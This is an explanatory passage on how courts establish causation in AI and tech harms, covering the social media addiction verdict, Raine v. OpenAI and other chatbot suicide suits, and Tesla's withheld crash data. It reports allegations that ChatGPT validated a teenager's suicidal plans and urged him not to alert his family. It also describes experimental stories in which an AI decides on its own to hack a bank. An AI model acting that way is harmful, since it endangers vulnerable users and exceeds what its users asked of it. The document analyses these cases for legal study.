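| A | 50% | 2% | 47.6% |
| B | 30% | 3% | 42.9% |
| C | 20% | 1% | 9.5% |

One of the three certainly wrote the answer, but none is even 50% likely to have done so, so under the ordinary rule the visitor loses against each of them. Dividing the damages by market share would make them pay 50%, 30% and 20%, which would be unfair to C, whose model makes the mistake least often. Dividing damages this way worked for the drug DES because all the companies used the same formula, and courts have mostly refused to extend the rule to products that differ in how dangerous they are, such as goods containing asbestos.

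The last column would be a better basis for dividing the damages, and the makers of DES could never have offered it, but it requires all three companies to have kept the right version of their models. The website, which chose the models and kept no record, is also a more obvious defendant for the visitor to sue.

**Loss of a chance.** In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), doctors in Washington State diagnosed a man's lung cancer late, which allegedly cut his chance of surviving five years from 39% to 25%. He would probably have died anyway, so his family would have recovered nothing under the ordinary rule, but the court let the claim go to a jury. Courts that accept such claims usually treat the lost chance as the injury and award that fraction of the full damages, here 14%.

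The fraction differs slightly from the probability that the delay killed him. Of 100 such patients, 75 die after a late diagnosis and 61 would have died after a prompt one. If the delay saved nobody, it killed 14 of the 75, so the probability is about 19%.

The loss-of-chance rule suits cases where an AI system overlooks a tumour, because investigators can rerun the system on the stored scan, and cancer statistics show roughly how much a delay reduces a patient's chances. But the result would depend heavily on where the patient lived. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), the House of Lords rejected a similar claim by a man whose chance of being cured had fallen from 42% to 25% because of a delay. In *Bromme v. Pavitt* (1992), a California appeal court held that a family can't recover damages for a death if the patient had no better than an even chance of survival with proper treatment. The family could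 not avoid that threshold by relying on the "substantial factor" test.

### Why courts wanted the risk to double

Some US courts have required a risk ratio above 2 when the only evidence of specific causation is a study of other people. They use this threshold because at a ratio of exactly 2, half of the cases among exposed people are in excess of the number expected without exposure. If we know nothing else about a claimant, there is then an even chance that the exposure caused their harm, and a higher ratio raises that chance above 50%.

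The best-known examples concern Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. Two boys born with limb defects sued its maker in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*. A federal appeals court reconsidered the case in 1995 and held that their experts had to show that the drug more than doubled the risk. Evidence that the drug might have caused the defects was not enough, and the boys lost without a trial. In *Merrell Dow v. Havner* (1997), the Supreme Court of Texas used the same reasoning to overturn a jury's award to a girl born with a malformed hand. It also warned that a study showing more than a doubled risk was not a "litmus test", since the study could be badly designed or involve people very different from the claimant.

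The threshold prevents an obvious injustice. If a product has a risk ratio of 1.1 and courts let everyone with the disease win, then on the simplest reading of the figures, ten of every eleven successful claimants would have fallen ill anyway.

Epidemiologists object that the excess fraction may understate the probability of causation. It is only a minimum when an exposure also prevents some cases, and Greenland and Robins showed that it can miss cases in which the exposure made the harm happen sooner. The estimate is also rarely precise enough for a strict threshold. Studies that find risk ratios of 1.9 and 2.1 will usually be compatible with each other, yet under a threshold of 2 one claimant would lose and the other might win.

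The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, objects for a different reason in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US injury law. It calls a fixed threshold "usually inappropriate" because claimants often have evidence about themselves as well as about a group. Suppose a chatbot has a risk ratio of 1.5 for a first episode of psychosis. Of every 15 users who have an episode, 10 would be expected to have one without the chatbot, so the probability that the chatbot caused a given user's episode is one third. Suppose also that drugs explain 6 of those 10 cases and none of the other 5. A claimant whose drug tests were clean is among the remaining 9 cases, 5 of which are due to the chatbot, so the probability that it caused his episode is 56%.

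That calculation can also weaken a claim. A claimant who had taken drugs would have no case, even if the ratio for all users was 3. The Restatement's position therefore seems better, provided somebody has measured how common the other causes are. An expert who merely says he has "ruled them out" may have missed causes he did not think of.

### Which experts the jury may hear

A case can end before any jury hears it if the judge excludes the claimant's experts. In the first round of the Bendectin case, in 1993, the US Supreme Court told federal judges to check whether an expert's method is reliable. They may consider:

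- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so
- whether other specialists have reviewed and published it
- its known rate of error, and any standards for using it
- whether the relevant field accepts it

A replay of a chatbot should do well on this list if the other side can repeat it, but a drug side-effect score adapted to chatbots would do badly because nobody knows how often it is wrong.

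Some federal judges had left weaknesses in an expert's method for the jury to weigh. An amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702, in force since December 2023, makes clear that the side offering an expert must first convince the judge that the opinion is more likely than not based on sufficient facts and a reliable method, reliably applied. Hollingsworth LLP complains in *The Social Media MDL Shows Why Rule 702 Must Be Properly Enforced* (2026) that some courts still leave these questions to jurors. The firm defends companies in such cases, so it has an interest in strict screening.

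California has its own rule for expert testimony, from *Sargon v. University of Southern California* (2012). A small maker of dental implants sued the university over a failed clinical trial, and its expert estimated the lost profits at up to a billion dollars by comparing the company with the industry's leaders. The state's Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the testimony as speculation. Judges must exclude opinions that lack a reasonable basis, but they may not choose between experts just because one is more persuasive. Law360's *Social Media Giants Must Face Expert Testimony On Harm* (2025) describes the test as similar to the federal one.

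### K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury applied these rules to YouTube and Instagram. The claimant, a 20-year-old known as K.G.M. or Kaley, had begun using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9 or 11 (news reports differ). She testified that as a child she was on social media "all day long", and she blamed the apps for depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. According to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026), the case was a test for about 2,000 others.

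The companies insisted throughout that there was no scientific proof that social media causes mental illness. Official bodies had not agreed either. In 2023, a committee of the US National Academies reviewed the research and found that it did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. The same year, the US Surgeon General cited a study of 6,595 adolescents in which those who spent more than three hours a day on social media had twice the risk of poor mental health. The researchers had not assigned the adolescents to different amounts of use, so the difference may have had other causes. Even if social media did double the risk, the probability that it caused a particular heavy user's poor mental health would be only 50%.

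In *Social Media Cases* (2025), Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court ruled on whether eleven expert witnesses could testify about general causation. She admitted ten but barred all of them from discussing what the companies had intended, according to Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm* (2025). *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs’ Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases* (Bronstad, 2025) reports that Kuhl considered their methods reliable.

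*Social Media Judge Eyes Users' Authority to Testify on Distress* (Bloomberg Tax) reports that Judge Kuhl had also asked whether, without expert witnesses, users could testify that social media had caused some of their own distress. In federal litigation over the cholesterol drug Lipitor, a court had excluded the experts, refused to let patients say that the drug gave them diabetes, and ended the cases. *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that at a later hearing, a lawyer for the companies argued that only an expert can identify the medical cause of a physical injury. Kuhl asked where the dividing line was for emotional distress. The answer could matter a good deal for newer AI products, because people may blame them for distress long before anyone has done a proper study.

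Shortly before the trial, Kuhl allowed evidence of bullying by other children and opinions on cause that doctors had formed while treating a patient, according to MLex's *Calif. judge draws evidentiary lines ahead of bellwether social-media trial* (2026). The bullying evidence helped the defendants by offering a rival explanation, while the doctors' opinions helped the plaintiff because a treating doctor can speak about specific causation.

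At the trial, Meta pointed to medical records that described emotional and physical abuse at home, and stressed that none of K.G.M.'s therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. A therapist's silence is weaker evidence than it seems if the therapist never asked about social media, but it is stronger than silence in a news report. YouTube mostly argued that it had barely contributed. *Instagram and YouTube found liable in landmark social media addiction trial* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that, according to YouTube's data, she had watched YouTube Shorts, its feed of endlessly scrolling short videos, for an average of about one minute a day since 2020. This was a sensible defence under a test that excludes trivial factors, although the average leaves out her use of the service as a younger child.

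Kuhl told the jurors to ignore the content of the posts and videos. A federal law, Section 230, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users publish, so K.G.M.'s lawyers attacked features such as infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and beauty filters. The jurors therefore had to compare her childhood with one in which Instagram was easier to stop using, rather than one without Instagram. That is hard to imagine, because an endless feed can do harm only if it has content. A chatbot's developer may find it harder to separate design from content, since its own model generates the text.

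The jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days. Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial* reports that at one point they told the judge they were struggling to agree about one of the two companies. They found that both companies had been negligent and had failed to warn of the danger, and that this was a substantial factor in K.G.M.'s harm. Huamani and Ortutay (2026) report in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* that only nine of the twelve jurors had to agree on each claim, and that two consistently dissented.

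| | Meta (70%) | YouTube (30%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
| Punitive damages | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
| **Total** | **$4.2 million** | **$1.8 million** | **$6 million** |

To award punitive damages, the jury had to find that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. California law requires "clear and convincing" evidence for that finding, a higher standard than for causation. The jury could therefore be less certain that the companies' behaviour had harmed K.G.M. than that it met the test for punitive damages.

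### Reading the verdict as evidence

The jury found it more likely than not that careless design contributed more than trivially to one young woman's illness. It did not estimate a risk ratio and did not have to explain its reasoning. Scientists can learn almost nothing from the verdict about how many teenagers Instagram makes depressed.

The 51% certainty said to be required of jurors and the 95% said to be required of scientists measure different things. Scientists usually set a 5% threshold for the chance of getting data at least as striking as theirs if there were no effect, which is different from the probability that there is no effect. A jury can reasonably find for a claimant when the studies are inconclusive, if the evidence about that person is good. Equally, a verdict for Meta would not have shown that Instagram is safe.

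In the 70/30 split, the jurors were dividing responsibility between the two companies that remained in the case, not measuring what had caused K.G.M.'s depression. The two shares add up to 100%, so they include nothing for the abuse at home, or for TikTok and Snap, which had settled with her before the trial.

We also cannot treat the verdict as representative of the other cases. Huamani and Ortutay describe the test cases as randomly selected, but either side can settle a case it expects to go badly, so the cases that reach a verdict are no longer a random sample.

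The trial produced material that researchers can use. According to an internal Meta memo shown to jurors, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep coming back to Instagram as to competing apps. The memo is evidence about habit rather than illness, but outsiders could not have collected it themselves. The experts also had to defend their methods against well-paid opponents, which is a harsher test than most published papers get. Kuhl ruled that those methods were reliable, but this only allowed jurors to hear the results and did not establish that they were right.

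### The appeals and the cases that settled

On 9 June 2026, Kuhl denied a new trial. Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) reports that she rejected the companies' Section 230 argument and wrote that there was "substantial evidence" that Instagram's design had harmed K.G.M. regardless of content. In law, that phrase means enough evidence for a reasonable jury to rely on. Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents K.G.M., makes a stronger claim than the words Insurance Journal quotes. Its *Court Upholds Historic $6M Verdict Against Meta and Google* says that she "affirmed" that the design was a substantial factor.

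Meta and YouTube appealed in July, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) and Newsradio WFLA Orlando's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026). If they win on Section 230, the appeal may leave the dispute about causation unresolved.

The next Los Angeles trial would have been a useful comparison because a second jury would have had to weigh evidence of other causes. It combined the claims of two young women, S.J. from Illinois, who was 16, and K.D.B. from Mississippi, who was 18. Both blamed social media for depression, anxiety and eating disorders. In April, Kuhl had refused to exclude evidence of other causes, such as sexual assault, from the coordinated cases, as Daily Journal's *Alternative cause evidence allowed in social media addiction trial* (2026) reports. But Meta, TikTok and YouTube settled, and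 Snap followed on 2 November during jury selection, according to Claims Journal's *Snap Finalizing Settlement to Avoid LA Trial on Addiction Claims* (2026).

The federal cases before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland have gone similarly. *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial* (Daily Journal, 2026) reports that she screened the defendants' science too, and excluded key opinions of their experts. In the first test case, a school district in Breathitt County, Kentucky, sought to recover the cost of dealing with pupils' mental health. Fortune (2026) reports that all four companies settled the case in May, a month before trial. Legal Examiner puts the total at $27 million.

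A trial of four states' claims against Meta began in August. It ended within about a week, when Meta agreed to pay $17 billion over ten years to settle with 47 states. Ortutay and Chan (2026) report in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* that Meta also promised daily time limits for children, no notifications during school hours and an independent auditor. About 30% of the money depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar measures and paying a matching sum.

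| Case | Outcome | Did a jury decide what caused a particular person's illness? |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico v. Meta, March 2026 | $375 million verdict for misleading consumers about safety | No |
| K.G.M., March 2026 | $6 million verdict, followed by appeals | Yes |
| Breathitt County schools, May 2026 | Settlement | No |
| States v. Meta, August 2026 | $17 billion settlement | No |
| S.J. and K.D.B., November 2026 | Settlements on undisclosed terms | No |

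The sums are a poor measure of the strength of the causal evidence. Meta had told the court that penalties in the states' case could reach $1.4 trillion, a figure that legal experts thought unlikely, if not impossible. A company facing even a small chance of a loss on that scale has good reason to pay whether or not its product made anyone ill. Claimants who settle get money sooner and avoid the risk of losing, but people still waiting for trial get no finding they could cite.

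## When a person's decision comes between the AI system and the harm

Families who blame a chatbot for a death also have no such finding to cite, and their cases raise a further difficulty. Someone who dies by suicide or shoots another person has decided to act, and courts treat a deliberate act differently from a mistake like that of the woman with weak kidneys, who wanted a safe dose and followed a wrong answer.

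The best-known example is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025.

### The parents' case

In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, the parents do not argue that ChatGPT malfunctioned. They argue that it worked as OpenAI had designed it, and that the design led to their son's death in several steps:

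1. OpenAI gave its GPT-4o model a memory of past conversations, a human-like manner and a tendency to validate whatever the user felt.
2. In May 2024 it told the model not to "change or quit the conversation" when users discussed their mental health. In February 2025 it took self-harm off its list of disallowed content and moved it to a section about taking extra care.
3. Adam came to treat ChatGPT as his closest confidant. He used it for less than an hour a day in December 2024 and for nearly four hours a day by March.
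4. ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, gave him practical help with his plans and offered to draft a note to his parents.

The second step is weaker than it looks. The parents say a 2022 rule made ChatGPT refuse any discussion of suicide, but the passage they quote covers content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, which doesn't clearly include a teenager saying he feels hopeless. Under the newer guidance, the model was also supposed to offer crisis resources and not encourage or enable self-harm. If ChatGPT helped Adam with his plans, it broke OpenAI's own rules. That would be better evidence that the company's safeguards failed than that it wanted this behaviour.

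There is good evidence that the safeguards could fail. According to the complaint, GPT-4o scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions when OpenAI tested it with single questions, but 73.5% in longer conversations. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that its safeguards can be less reliable in long interactions.

According to the complaint, Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plan in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him, and ChatGPT asked him not to. This is the complaint's most important exchange for causation, because if he would otherwise have left the sign and his family would have seen it, ChatGPT's answer removed a specific chance of rescue. The parents also say that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that nothing ended the conversations or alerted his family.

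One of their figures is much weaker evidence. Altman estimated in an interview that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked to ChatGPT about suicide and still died, and the complaint treats this as an admission of an epidemic. ChatGPT has so many users that we would expect many such deaths even if it had no effect.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI replied in November 2025 that a full reading of the chat history shows the death "was not caused by ChatGPT", Insurance Journal reports. According to the company, Adam told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts had recurred for several years before he first used it. The complaint itself quotes him as saying they began when he was about 11. He also reportedly wrote that a new depression medication was making the thoughts worse, and the drug carries a warning about this risk in teenagers. In his last weeks, he told ChatGPT that people he trusted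 had ignored his requests for help.

OpenAI also says that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he found information about suicide elsewhere, including on another AI platform. The company argues that he misused the product, and that he should not have used it without parental consent or bypassed its protective measures (Davies, 2025, *OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused teenager’s suicide, claims 16-year-old misused chatbot*). OpenAI's terms also prohibit asking for advice about self-harm, according to TechSpot.

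The referrals may be OpenAI's best argument. The parents say that a safer chatbot would have refused to discuss suicide and sent their son to get help. If ChatGPT told him more than 100 times to get help and he carried on, OpenAI can argue that the safer chatbot would not have saved him.

The parents can reply that advice to seek help means little if the chatbot then continues as before. Even if every referral was a response to a flagged message, 100 referrals would cover only about a quarter of the 377 flagged messages. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told reporters that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

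### Sorting the arguments

The two sides often answer different questions. OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT did not cause the death covers at least four claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Argument | What it concerns | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT talked him out of alerting his family | But-for cause | The full exchange, and how he had responded to offers of help before |
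| A safer chatbot would have made no difference | But-for cause | What he did after each referral or refusal |
| He had been suicidal for years | Rival cause | Medical and school records from before September 2024 |
| His medication made the thoughts worse | Rival cause | Dates and doses, compared with his messages |
| He made the decision himself | Superseding cause | His state of mind, and what OpenAI could foresee |
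| He broke the terms of use | Superseding cause, or his share of the fault | How often teenagers did the same, and whether OpenAI knew |
| OpenAI rushed its safety tests | Fault | Test results and internal messages |

Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts and ChatGPT's answers may both have been but-for causes, like the outdated leaflet and the missing instruction in the medicine case. The earlier thoughts don't explain why he got worse when he did, since he had lived with them for about five years. The medication could explain the timing if he started taking it shortly before he got worse, and pharmacy records should quickly settle whether he did.

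The parents' evidence about timing has a similar problem. They say that Adam's use rose sharply after OpenAI changed its guidance on 12 February 2025, but a teenager who was getting worse for another reason might also have used the chatbot more. OpenAI could check whether other teenagers' conversations about self-harm grew longer in the same weeks. If they did not, the change in guidance would be a poor explanation for Adam's behaviour.

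**But-for cause.** Most people who survive a suicide attempt do not later die by suicide, so we can't assume that Adam would have died anyway. But his parents have to show that a particular change would probably have saved him. Suppose jurors think there is a 70% chance that an alert would have led his parents to act in time, and a 70% chance that he would then have survived. The chance that the alert would have saved him is then 49%, just short of the civil standard of more than 50%. The parents could have a stronger case if they proposed a different change, such as a chatbot that told him to show his mother what he had written.

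The parents' claim that OpenAI should have warned them raises the same question. They say they would have monitored or prevented his use if they had been properly warned. Almost any parent would sincerely believe this afterwards, so evidence of how these parents responded to warnings about other apps would be more useful than their testimony.

American courts have often treated suicide as a superseding cause, a deliberate act that breaks the causal link between the defendant's conduct and the death. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal court made an exception for a defendant who negligently causes a mental condition in which the person can't resist the impulse to commit suicide. If the person could have controlled the impulse, the suicide still breaks the link. Under that rule, OpenAI would want to show that Adam planned carefully over months, and his parents would want to show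 that he was too ill, too young or too dependent on the chatbot to choose freely.

The parents have another reply that seems stronger. OpenAI built its self-harm safeguards because some users would be suicidal. Courts generally don't let a defendant escape liability by pointing to a later act if the risk of that act is what made the defendant's conduct careless.

The misuse argument has the same weakness. In California, misuse defeats a product claim only if it was so unusual that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. A teenager using a homework tool without his parents' formal consent is easy to foresee. Deliberately getting round safeguards is a better argument for OpenAI, although its strength depends on how much effort that took. Misuse that falls short of a complete defence can still reduce the damages.

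**Fault.** According to the complaint, OpenAI compressed months of planned safety tests into a week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google event. That would be evidence of carelessness. But the parents would still have to connect the carelessness to the death, as in the case of the night-watchman whom the hospital sent home. They could try, for example, to show that longer tests would have revealed the problem with long conversations.

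OpenAI could also deny that it had a duty to prevent a suicide. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), California's Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no legal duty to refer him to a professional. The parents would answer that they are suing over a product that allegedly helped their son plan his death, and that this is worse than failing to send him to a doctor.

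### What chat logs add to a psychological autopsy

Several of these arguments depend on what Adam was thinking. The usual way to find out is a psychological autopsy, in which investigators reconstruct a dead person's state of mind from records and from interviews with relatives, friends and doctors. Researchers in Los Angeles developed the method in the late 1950s to help the coroner decide whether unclear deaths were suicides.

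The method's obvious weakness is that everyone interviewed already knows the outcome. In a lawsuit, the relatives may also be claimants. Institutions can misuse the method too. After an explosion killed 47 sailors on the battleship USS *Iowa* in 1989, the US Navy blamed one of the dead, Clayton Hartwig, partly because an FBI analysis of his life had concluded that he wanted to die. Most of the psychologists Congress consulted doubted that analysis, and later technical tests pointed to a possible accident. In 1991 the Navy said it could not establish the cause and apologised to his family.

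A complete chat log avoids some of these problems. Adam wrote his messages before anyone knew the outcome, and each has a date and time. As with the engineer's conversations, an investigator can check who first raised a subject, and whether Adam's mood got worse before or after a particular answer. The log also includes his wish that someone would find out and stop him. A relative could not have reported this wish, and it suggests that he was still undecided when he wrote it.

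But the log has to be complete. One of the complaint's most striking passages, in which ChatGPT compared itself favourably with Adam's brother, quotes about 40 words of a reply that PolitiFact found was 384 words long. The rest might make the passage look better or worse. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the parents quoted the chats selectively and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal. A December 2025 update adds that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed.

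OpenAI's count of more than 100 referrals is also selective, because a total doesn't show when the referrals occurred or what the chatbot wrote next. A fairer method would have both sides agree on categories, such as "urges him to tell someone" and "discourages him from telling someone", and have independent readers sort every reply into them.

Even a complete log leaves a lot out:

- It doesn't cover life away from the chatbot. Adam's message that people had ignored his cries for help is evidence that he felt ignored, but only those people can say what he had told them.
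- It may contain deliberate falsehoods. Somebody who wants to get past a safeguard may claim that a question is for a story.
- It can't show what he would have thought without ChatGPT, since many of his messages were responses to what it had just written.

Investigators reading a single transcript also have nothing to compare it with. After a death, a sentence in the log can look decisive, but ChatGPT may have sent similar sentences to thousands of people who are still alive. Investigators could test this by giving clinicians conversations from users who died and from similar users who did not, without revealing which were which. If the clinicians couldn't tell them apart, a court should be wary of an expert who claims to identify the cause of death from one transcript. The study would need conversations that OpenAI holds, and strict protection for users' privacy.

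### What the courts have decided so far

None of the main chatbot cases has produced a finding on causation. Most of the rulings so far concern procedure or whether a claim may proceed.

| Case | Who acted | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | A boy of 16 who died | Coordinated with similar cases in San Francisco |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | A boy of 14 who died | Most claims allowed to proceed in May 2025, settled in January 2026 |
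| Federal suit against OpenAI over a murder-suicide | A man who killed his mother and himself | Judge refused to pause the case in April 2026 |
| Suit against OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting | A gunman | OpenAI filed a motion in September 2026 |
| State attorneys general v. OpenAI | Many different users | Filed in October 2026 |

In January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that the Raine case be coordinated with others. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases, while MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 and adds that they were on hold until a trial judge took over. By July there were about two dozen, and the claimants' lawyers expected at least 50, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path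 forward* (2026). In August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, was still approving the claimants' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Tech Justice Law (2026), which also represents the Raines, announced three more suits in October.

Coordination should help with shared questions, such as how OpenAI tested GPT-4o, but it can't settle specific causation, because each person's history and conversations were different.

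*Garcia* got further before it settled. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the companion app Character.AI, its founders and Google over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III, who had used the app. In May 2025 the judge accepted that the app was a product for the purposes of the claims about defects in its design, and declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) makes the decision sound more final than it was. At that point a judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true and asks whether they would be enough to win. The judge therefore did not decide whether the app had caused Sewell's death, and because the case settled, no jury did either.

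The murder-suicide ruling provides even less evidence about cause. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the judge decided only whether the case overlapped too much with the state court cases.

The Florida State University case, which a widow brought over the April 2025 shooting there, differs from *Raine* in who made the decision. The victims had not chosen to use ChatGPT, so nobody can accuse them of misusing it, but another person's crime came between the chatbot and the deaths. The central questions would be whether the gunman would have acted without ChatGPT's answers and whether his messages made an attack foreseeable. Causation is much harder to establish when a shooter had already decided to attack and asked for facts he could easily have found elsewhere than when a chatbot encouraged him for weeks. OpenAI's motion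 and the widow's allegations are arguments, not evidence of which kind of case this is.

Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after a similar suit by Florida in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". Like New Mexico in its case against Meta, the states may be able to win by showing that OpenAI made misleading claims about safety, without proving what caused any one person's death.

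### Whom people see as the cause

If one of these cases reaches a jury, ordinary people will have to decide how much the chatbot, its user and its developer each contributed. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments on how people make such judgements, with 689 participants from the UK and US. Each participant read a short invented story in which somebody's exchange with an AI system ended in the hacking of bank accounts, then rated from 0 to 100 how far each party had caused the losses.

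| Story | Human's rating | AI's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human tells AI to hack the bank, and it does | 82 | 62 |
| Human asks AI for money, and it decides to hack the bank | 51 | 80 |
| AI tells human to hack the bank, and he does | 84 | 56 |
| AI tells human to get money, and he decides to hack the bank | 93 | 27 |

When a human told an AI system to hack a bank, or the AI system told the human to, study participants considered the human the greater cause. Carro and Lagnado suggest that this is because people see an AI system as less free to choose than a human.

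The third story is the closest to a chatbot that urges someone to do harm. Participants also rated how likely the losses would have been without each party. The average rating was 31 without the AI and 23 without the human, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants therefore saw the two as roughly equal but-for causes, yet still rated the human as much more of a cause, which suggests that their idea of a "cause" included a judgement about blame.

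That would help OpenAI, but the results of another experiment would help the parents. Its scenarios added a developer who had either ignored a test showing that the system could attack banks or skipped the tests. Participants rated the developer as about as much a cause of the harm as a user who had ordered the hacking or an AI that had chosen it. Mentioning the developer lowered the user's rating but left the AI's largely unchanged. The parents' lawyers therefore have good reason to talk about OpenAI's rushed tests, even though the tests are mainly evidence of fault rather than causation.

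These results are a poor basis for predicting the Raine verdict. None of the experiments combined an AI that gives instructions with a careless developer, and a bank robber is a poor substitute for a suicidal teenager. Participants also read undisputed facts and answered alone, whereas jurors hear rival experts, receive legal instructions and argue with one another. The results may fit the Florida State University case better, because an adult there allegedly harmed other people.

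The experiments support one precaution. A judge could first ask jurors whether the person would have survived if the chatbot had behaved differently, and only then ask how to divide the responsibility. A juror who blames the user most could still answer yes to the first question.

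## Denial, withheld evidence and the burden of proof

Jurors can decide whether an AI system caused a harm only from the evidence they see, and the company they are judging often holds most of the relevant evidence. It can withhold that evidence and pay experts to dispute everyone else's.

### How the tobacco industry produced doubt

In December 1953, executives of the leading American tobacco companies met in a New York hotel to discuss new research linking cigarettes to cancer. On the advice of a public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton, they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers in January 1954, promising to pay for research into the link. Much of the research they funded looked for other causes of disease, such as heredity and stress. Brown & Williamson, one of the companies, described the strategy in a 1969 memo: "Doubt is our product." In 2006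 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that the companies had committed fraud by publicly denying dangers they had known about for decades.

Smokers who sued tobacco companies had to prove that cigarettes caused their illness. The companies never had to show that cigarettes were safe, so doubt about the cause was enough for them to win. For about forty years, no smoker who sued collected any damages.

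An objection can be useful even if an interested party pays for it. In the 1950s the statistician Ronald Fisher, a paid consultant to British tobacco manufacturers, suggested that some genes might make people both smoke and develop cancer, and proposed looking for evidence in twins. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied with an early sensitivity analysis, which showed that to explain the link, such genes would have to be many times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers. Nobody found genes that fit this description, and later studies of identical twins found more lung cancer in the twin who smoked. Fisher was wrong, but his objection could be tested, whereas the industry kept calling for more research without saying which result would satisfy it.

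It therefore helps to ask whether critics name evidence that would change their minds, and whether they disclose the data they hold. OpenAI's argument that Adam Raine was suicidal before he used ChatGPT meets the first test, because old medical records could support or refute it. A developer that merely says there is "no proof" that chatbots worsen delusions names no such evidence, and its denial is weaker still if outsiders need its records to do the study. Claimants' experts should face the same questions, including which finding would persuade them that the product was harmless.

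### The crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida. He had switched on Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. McGee told police that he dropped his phone and looked down, according to Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (2025). The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

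Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that, right after the crash, the car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot" of data showing what its cameras had detected. Tesla's system confirmed receipt, and the car marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do. About two months later, a police investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted. The technician later stated that he had never switched on the unit holding the snapshot, but Tesla withdrew his account after finding evidence that contradicted it.

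From May 2023 the victims' lawyers asked Tesla for the data, and Tesla repeatedly answered that it had produced everything. In 2024 the lawyers recovered the computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot unit to see what it held, but a hacker working for the victims, known online as greentheonly, objected that this could destroy the data. He searched a forensic copy instead, and within minutes found the missing data and confirmation that Tesla had received it.

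Tesla then admitted that the snapshot had been on its servers all along. It said it had searched under the two identifiers it normally uses, found nothing, and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot. Its lawyer called the company "clumsy". The victims' lawyers alleged a deliberate cover-up, and a manager on Tesla's Autopilot team testified that someone had probably acted to delete the copy in the central database.

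In her *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Judge Beth Bloom found Tesla negligent but saw too little evidence that it had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy anything. The victims had asked her to enter judgment against Tesla, or at least to treat the defect as proved. She refused, partly because they now had the data three months before trial, but ordered Tesla to pay their costs of recovering and analysing it.

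That remedy worked only because the police had kept the parts for five years. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), a lawyer recalls cases in which an insurer sold the wreck and its parts ended up all over North America. Greentheonly says that Tesla has since tightened its controls and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today.

### What the recovered data showed

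Both sides claimed the snapshot helped them. A video made from it shows the car detecting the parked vehicle from about 170 feet away and a pedestrian from about 116 feet. Tesla's lawyer said it proved that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The victims' lawyers said the car had detected the danger and failed to warn him.

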